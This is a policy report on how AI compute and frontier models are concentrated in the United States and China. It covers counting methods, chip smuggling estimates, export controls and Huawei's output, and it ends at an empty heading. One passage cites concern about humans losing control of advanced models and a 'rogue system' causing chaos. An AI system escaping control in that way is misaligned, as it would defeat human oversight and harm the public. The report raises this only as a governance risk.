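# The concentration of AI computing power and leading models in the United States and China as a basis for governing AI between them

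## The argument from concentration and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China own most of the world's AI computing power and build nearly all of its strongest AI models. Many analysts conclude from this that if the most dangerous systems can come from only these two countries, their governments could manage the worst of the danger between them, and an agreement that left either one out would fail. The premise also appears in Chinese work. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) opens by calling for the "two major AI powers" to work together on governing the technology.

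The United States and China are far from equal. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the inputs to AI, reports in its tracker *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Whether the two countries count as two powers, or as one power and a distant second, affects every step of the argument.

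### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced on 7 April that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). As newer models appear, a model can drop behind the frontier within a year without becoming any less dangerous.

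Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run such models, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text cut into short pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is simple:

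training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B, therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train.

Training compute measures the computation used to train a model. Analysts measure a stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from chips it designed itself. The unit makes different chips comparable, but it relies on rated speeds that a chip may not reach in real work.

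An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. People can then modify the model, remove its safeguards, and use it without the developer's knowledge. The leading American developers mostly keep their parameters private and sell access through their own or their partners' servers.

Export controls are US and allied rules that limit which advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines Chinese entities can buy or use. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. President Biden presented the move partly as help for American industry, but The Japan Times (2023) described arms control as a second agenda at the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Officials hoped that denying the Chinese military these chips might slow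 its work on AI weapons and give governments time to write rules.

### Why more compute has meant more capable models

A larger model can store more patterns in its parameters, and a longer training run exposes it to more patterns worth storing. Both require more compute. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much training compute, techniques shared across the field, the developer's own methods and peculiarities of each model contributed to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2,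 enough to lift a model from 50% to about 69%. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared advances in technique were equivalent to about a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only about a third of the variation, so the result applies mainly to the most capable models. The data also stop in early 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

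### The five claims

Writers who reason from concentration to a bilateral agreement seldom spell out every step. Set out in full, the argument has five:

1. The United States and China hold most of the world's compute and the strongest models, and will go on doing so for some time.
2. The most dangerous capabilities appear first where compute is concentrated.
3. Some of the resulting risks would harm both states.
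4. Two parties can reach and check an agreement more easily than many can.
5. An agreement between these two would cover enough of the danger to be worth having.

The opening claim overlooks that companies, not governments, own most of the chips and build the models. An agreement between governments can work only if each can make its companies comply. There is some evidence that both can. MacCarthy and Schonander report that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory model registration and testing that Chinese regulators have built up over four years.

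For the claim about where dangerous capabilities first appear, the fullest reasoning comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They picture a developer who invests a sum of money, *i*. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys, a conversion they write as *f_h*. The quality of the available algorithms determines how much performance those operations yield, written *f_a*. So performance is

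*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

and both conversions improve every year. Two things follow. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Since both happen at once, the biggest spenders stay ahead and meet each new capability first, and the rest of the world gets there later. Mertens and colleagues found the access effect in language models too. Among major developers, the least training compute that would reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 in their data.

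This conceptual model assumes that developers share equally in the improvements and that no ceiling on performance lets followers close in on the leader. If a developer releases a model's parameters or has them stolen, others can also use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and much of the argument depends on how long that is.

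Taken literally, their model also gives more reason to focus on one country than on two. If dangerous capabilities appear first where the most compute is, they should appear first in the United States. China is the most likely place for them to appear next, so the length of the delay matters.

The claim of shared risk is only that some of the dangers fall on both states. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Kyle Chan names cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists and criminals. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) emphasizes the risk of humans losing control of advanced models. It adds that Beijing has a motive of its own, because a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten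 the Communist Party's hold on power. In both works, the case for cooperation rests on self-interest and doesn't require the governments to trust each other.

The claim about two parties is only a comparison. A deal between two governments has fewer interests to reconcile and fewer places to inspect than a deal among fifty, but it may still be out of reach. Sheehan starts from the observation that the United States and China build the most advanced systems, yet he thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present. Sympathetic writers doubt this claim more openly than the other four.

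A new agreement between the two governments could not control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or developers in other countries who catch up as training gets cheaper. Whether it would still cover enough of the danger depends on the size of these gaps and on the agreement's purpose. An agreement that delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by two years could be well worth having, but it would be worth little if defenders did not use that time.

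### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who accept the argument often mean different things by it. The weak conclusion is that both countries must take part, because an agreement on the most severe risks fails if either stays out. The strong conclusion is that the two countries are enough without others.

The weak conclusion rests on the claims about where compute is and where dangerous capabilities arise. It requires that each country could produce such a capability without the other, soon enough to matter. A tenth of the world's compute may be plenty for China to do so. The conclusion depends on whether a Chinese developer outside the agreement could reach a dangerous level, and China's share relative to America's affects this only indirectly. The conclusion does not require that a deal be easy to reach or check, or that it cover most of the danger. It does not strictly require shared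 risk either, though without shared risk neither government would have much reason to take part.

The strong conclusion depends on all five claims, and on more demanding versions of some of them. The concentration has to last as long as the agreement is supposed to work, and whatever lies outside the two countries has to stay small. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the two behind the weak conclusion have a 64% chance of both being true, and all five have about a 33% chance. The numbers are only an illustration, and the claims are not really independent, but a person can find every claim plausible and still have good reason to doubt the strong conclusion.

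If a developer in a third country built a frontier model next year, that would cast serious doubt on the strong conclusion, but the weak one would still hold with that country added to the negotiations.

### From Kissinger and Allison to the 2026 versions

The best-known early statement of the argument appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", the only countries with the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They argued that this gave the two a narrow window in which to set limits, and urged Biden and Xi Jinping to meet and discuss it. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had been less hopeful four years earlier. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reported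 his doubt that AI arms control could work at all, since states would develop the technology in secret, and quoted him as saying, "The other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons."

Kissinger and Allison drew on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear superiority but still found common interests, above all in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to other states that could threaten them both. They also saw limits to the comparison. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. Inspectors can count warheads, but much of AI's progress happens in laboratories and in people's heads. AI also moves too fast for negotiations that last decades.

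The nuclear precedent fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one. The two superpowers were indispensable, but they did not stop Britain and France from building their own bombs, and their effort to halt the spread of the weapons relied on a treaty that, by Kissinger and Allison's count, 186 countries have joined. Kissinger and Allison did not claim that two countries are enough for AI either. They expected the United States and China to go first and others to follow, with a global order becoming necessary in the longer run, including an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

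An early reply, The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing chip controls aimed at China. The objection has force because the concentration that makes a two-party deal look feasible also gives the leading party a way to hold the other back.

Brookings authors returned to the argument in 2026, around the time of Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing that May. In the interview with Hass, Chan argued that the two countries were "uniquely positioned" to address AI misuse because they develop the most advanced systems. He proposed non-binding safety guidelines, limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. He wants common guidelines because of what he calls safety arbitrage, in which a malicious user looks for the least restrictive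 model in either country. This is a good reason to include both countries, but also a reason to worry about any third country whose models come close, since the same user could go there.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander made an even more modest proposal for regular exchanges between technical experts on testing and safeguards, with no bargaining or treaty, and perhaps with more countries later. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The premise about two AI powers hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but the proposals built on it differ a good deal. Kissinger and Allison had called for arms control, whereas the 2026 Brookings proposals were for non-binding guidelines, a hotline and an exchange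 of good practice. These proposals are also closer to what the two governments have done so far. After the two leaders' September summit, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported a channel for AI incidents and further dialogue.

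## How AI computing power is counted and divided between the two countries

Analysts have four main ways to work out a country's share of AI compute. They can count the chips located in the country, the chips its companies own, the compute its developers used to train their published models, or the compute its companies rent abroad. For China, the results range from about 5% to 15% of the world total.

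Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power differ partly because one chip can count for several countries. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a chip in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The chip counts for Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership and China by use. If the developer trains a model on it and publishes the model, the training compute also counts for China. Chinese companies rent enough chips in Johor that the choice of counting method noticeably changes China's share.

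Most of the counts use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases on the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Chips located in each country

The shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from a database that Epoch AI launched on 27 October 2026. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and included chips that China makes itself. The figures cover chips supplied between 2022 and June 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, which also reports that the United States received 60–63% of the new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Recent deliveries dominate the total because sales have grown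 so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the United States keeps receiving 78% of new supply, its cumulative share will rise.

China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip that went to China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips alone would make China's share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is.

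H100-equivalents are also biased because they measure only peak arithmetic. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, also need fast memory and fast links between chips. Epoch has built an index for this kind of work. According to a Russian news report on the results, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so China's share of the capacity for running agents may be below 10%. Nvidia's H20, designed for China with reduced arithmetic performance but plenty of memory, would partly offset this disadvantage.

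Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based on Malaysian records would miss most of these shipments, even though they appear in Chinese records, so it is hard to know how much of the smuggled supply the 10% includes.

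### Where the 90% figure comes from

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists known AI clusters, which are large groups of chips that work together, and gives the United States about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Adding these shares is most likely the source of the common claim that the two countries control 90% of the world's AI compute. However, the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the American clusters in it made up 7.5–15% of world capacity and the Chinese ones 1.5–3%. Applying the shares to the whole world means assuming that the clusters missing from the dataset are split in the same way.

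This assumption was reasonable when no better data existed, but it is weak for China, where operators disclose less. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and described the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Other writers dropped these qualifications. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, gave 75% and 15% as shares of all the world's "frontier AI compute" and wrote that the United States "controls" its share. In March 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute was deployed in the United States.

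The 90% figure measures where known clusters were located in the spring of 2025, not who controlled them. The newer customs-based shares add up to 82%, which leaves 18% for the rest of the world instead of 10%. This is a sizeable difference for anyone who wants an agreement between two countries to cover nearly all compute.

### Chips owned by each country's companies

China's share is about half as large when compute is counted by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. Five American companies alone owned about 71%, so American companies owned at least 13 times as much as Chinese companies.

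To get these figures, Epoch takes the chips that the main manufacturers have sold and assigns them to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It infers which chips went to China partly from the chip model, since Nvidia and AMD designed some chips to comply with US export controls and sold nearly all of them to Chinese customers. Epoch counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company, so it attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic very little of the compute they use. Their suppliers are mostly American too, so this barely affects the national total. It matters much more for Chinese developers who rent from foreign companies. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

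### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the paper makes a separate estimate at each of these points.

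For the first estimate, the researchers added up alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of this comes from one US indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Another 111,000 or so are chips that seem to be missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The researchers lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. The median result was 530,000.

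For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. They assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled up the result to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 smuggled chips.

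Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and calculates the total. This produces a range of results instead of a single one. The researchers combined the two estimates by averaging the draws, giving more weight to the estimate based on documented cases.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling escapes notice. The researchers consider detection rates from 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Their central value draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

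Other estimates are in the same range. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch took some of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS.

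Trade documents reveal very little of this diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is about half a percent of the value alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries legally, although a US rule of 16 November 2026 now restricts this. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rentals were more important for training the most advanced models, since rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than chips made in China. They made up a third (roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents) of China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000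 chips.

Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The link to China is often inferred, because data centres seldom name their tenants.

ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. In April it estimated that rentals made up more than a third of China's compute. That estimate has since fallen to a fifth, at least partly because ChinaTalk adopted a new estimation model.

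### Adding up China's total

There is a quick way to check whether these estimates fit together. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the total is about 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be

3 × 660,000 ÷ 17,100,000 ≈ 12%

Both figures are for the end of 2025, but the world total is probably too low. In Stanford's quarterly series, the total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. Sales almost certainly did not collapse, so the data for the last quarter were most likely incomplete. Stanford's numbers come from Epoch AI, whose later publications imply a higher total. In April 2026, Epoch described Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly 25% of the world's compute, which implies a total of 20 million. The smuggling report describes 660,000 as roughly 3%, which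 implies 22 million. China's 2 million would be 9–10% of these totals.

"A third" is also rounded. According to Epoch AI, the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives 1.86 million, or 8.5% of the world total of 22 million. The world total does not need to rise by the same amount, because it already counts most smuggled chips as sales to other customers.

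The coverage does not match perfectly either. The world total covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman. It leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, so China's true share is probably a little higher.

Rented compute is additional to the 1.86 million H100-equivalents above. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented ones, and arrived at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. If a little over a third of these were rented, rented compute made up at least 0.9 million. The remaining 1.8 million is close to the 1.86 million, though the two estimates are not fully independent.

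| Part of China's supply, around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | 1.2 million | 5% |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 3% (1–7%) |
| Rented abroad | about 0.9 million | 4% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | about 13% |

The 5% by ownership and the 10% by location are therefore compatible, because the ownership figure covers only the top row of the table, while the location figure also includes some or all of the smuggled chips. China's share reaches 13% only if rented chips are counted, and another government could cut off access to those.

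ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino based on how much compute China's AI services need. He put the need at about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that 20% of installed chips are working at a given moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million installed. This almost matches Zakaria's count, but the match may well be luck. Corvino considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total anywhere between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

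The same calculation for late 2026 gives a similar share. If 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million. Stanford's series puts the world total at 12.6 million in mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over the following year, to about 33 million. At the same pace, it would have been close to 50 million by late November, and China's share would have been about 12%. This combines several rough estimates, but there is no sign in it of a large change in China's overall share.

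### Training compute of published models

The United States and China have their largest combined share of AI computing power when analysts count the compute used to train published models. Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database of notable models by year of publication. When a model's developers come from several countries, he divides its compute equally among those countries. In his chart, which runs to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute.

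The split between the two is much less certain. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but cautions that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have stopped reporting their training compute. Epoch estimates the missing figures, where possible from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from the numbers of parameters and tokens. When it has neither, it infers from a model's test scores how much compute the model probably took. Because these score-based estimates assume that more compute produces better models, they cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

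*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate that the United States has roughly 16 times as much training compute as China. If the estimate compares national totals, the United States would have about 94% of the two countries' combined training compute and China about 6%. However, the figure is second-hand and may instead compare the largest models on each side.

Counting only training compute also leaves out most of what chips do. Corvino estimates that China has about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and 431,000 for running models. Developers also use compute for experiments and for models they never publish. A country could host many chips and hardly appear in this count, as seems to be true of most countries in the remaining 18%. American cloud companies own some of the chips in those countries, and Chinese developers rent others.

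### What a ratio of seven to one means

A combined share of 82% would be the same if each country had 41%. To tell these cases apart, economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each share and adds up the results, so that large holders get more weight. For the shares by location, the two countries contribute

0.72² + 0.10² = 0.518 + 0.010 = 0.528

By this measure, the world's compute is concentrated in one country, the United States, which supplies 98% of the sum. Two countries with 41% of compute each would produce a sum of only 0.336. If China had no chips and its 10% were scattered in tiny amounts across many countries, the sum would fall only from 0.528 to about 0.518. Using the higher estimate of 13% for China makes little difference, since the United States would still supply 97%.

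The gap between individual sites can be even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. It identifies when a building starts up from the movement of its cooling fans, and estimates the building's power from its cooling equipment. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as all of China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's present size. Comparing two sites is a weaker guide to the gap between the countries than comparing national totals, because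 Huawei also has chips elsewhere.

Still, Horinger could train a very large model. Its rated speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Training often uses 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half that speed, and a large training run might achieve a third of the rated maximum. If Huawei could use all three buildings as a single cluster for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would get

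1.6 × 10²⁰ × ½ × ⅓ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than 250 times the training compute of a model the size of Llama 2 70B. Software problems or chip failures could reduce it considerably, but even a tenth of it would be enough for a large training run.

China therefore matters to an agreement mainly because of how much compute it has and what its developers do with it. The stronger reason for limiting the argument to two countries is that developers outside the United States and China train very few of the largest models. China's share of compute alone would be hard to use as a reason, since the rest of the world together hosts more. This supports the weak conclusion that both countries must take part, but it does not make them equals. In a bargain over compute, the United States would have about seven times as much to limit, and China would rely on smuggled and rented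 chips for more than half of its supply.

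## Whether chip supply and export controls will keep the division as it is

Chinese companies can get AI chips by making them, importing them under a US licence, smuggling them or renting them abroad. US export controls limit all of these routes. Whether China keeps its tenth of the world's compute depends on how effective the controls remain and how quickly Chinese factories can replace the blocked chips.

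### Where the rules hold China back

China's main problem is getting AI chips made, not designing them. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has its own Ascend line of AI chips, and Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba design chips too. McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that US rules keep Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, for instance by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Huawei evaded the rules for a time. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, it used a shell company to buy roughly $500 million worth of TSMC's wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, later added checks for chip factories and packaging companies in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence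 Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, is the chipmaking step China will find hardest to replace. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it extended them to machines made entirely outside the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the newer rule applies to foreign machines that contain an American chip, and that exporters have to presume every machine does. Chinese factories therefore rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. To print finer patterns, they expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its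 own advanced machines until after 2030.

The lithography limits carry over into fabrication. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's process is also less mature, and defects are especially costly on large chips. If defects occur at an average density *D*, the share of working dies (single pieces of silicon) with area *A* is roughly

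yield ≈ e^(−*D* × *A*)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of phone-sized dies (137 mm²) work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses dies of about 400 mm² instead of the 665 mm² dies in its 2025 chip, the 910C. At the defect density in the example, the change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%. The smaller dies also help explain why the newer chip is slower at arithmetic.

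High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most urgent shortage. It consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the processor, and without it a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM to China. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before the restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, that are only beginning to produce HBM in volume. The memory controls should therefore not have their full effect until 2027.

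China is strong in packaging, which joins the processor and the memory in one device. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms for decades. Most machines for bonding dies together also fall outside the export controls, although US rules cover the machines that fill the vertical connections with copper. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

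The controls at the last step, the data centre, apply to the chips. The October 2022 ban on sales to China covers AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The US government has since made one large exception, for Nvidia's H200, and closed one large gap, remote access to the chips.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's in 2026

Huawei cannot finish more AI chips than it has memory for. Based on how much memory Huawei can get from each source, Epoch AI estimates that it could finish 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

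| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The chip counts and the total of 880,000 come from Epoch AI. The split in the last column is based on Epoch AI's estimate that each Ascend 950 has about half the power of an H100, with the remainder assigned to the 910C. By this calculation, about 43% of Huawei's output depends on foreign memory that it can no longer buy legally.

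Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is 3.8% of that, or 6% at the most favourable end of the uncertainty range. Most of the gap comes from the quality of the chips:

- number of chips: 5.9 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.9
- power per chip: (23 ÷ 5.9) ÷ (0.88 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 6.6
- total: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei and Nvidia each supply only part of their country's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI chip production, so all Chinese makers would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if Nvidia were the only supplier outside China, their output would be less than 5% of the world's new compute, about half of China's share of the existing stock.

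H100-equivalents overstate Huawei's strength because they don't account for software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. They also understate Huawei's strength by leaving out memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the Ascend 950DT offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

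### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The estimate assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

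In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei does. Nvidia therefore produces almost 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 its lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still produces about 100 times as much. More Chinese memory would then help Huawei less than it would today, because Huawei's weaker processors would limit the gain. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should roughly match a chip that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

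The 1% estimate leaves out chips that use slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. If Huawei kept making them in large numbers, it would exceed 1%. Its published plans through 2029 do not include any, but a severe memory shortage could change those plans.

Epoch AI also modeled a very optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers have 18 times the HBM capacity they had at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

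A technical breakthrough could still prove the forecast wrong. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process by 2031. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. At the defect density in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1–2% of two-layer chips made from 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia will probably start stacking in 2028, with denser layers than Huawei's.

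Huawei could also get more out of weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Messages between distant chips share parts of the network, so performance will depend heavily on the software. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

A change in US policy could make the forecast wrong much sooner. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029.

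### H200 sales

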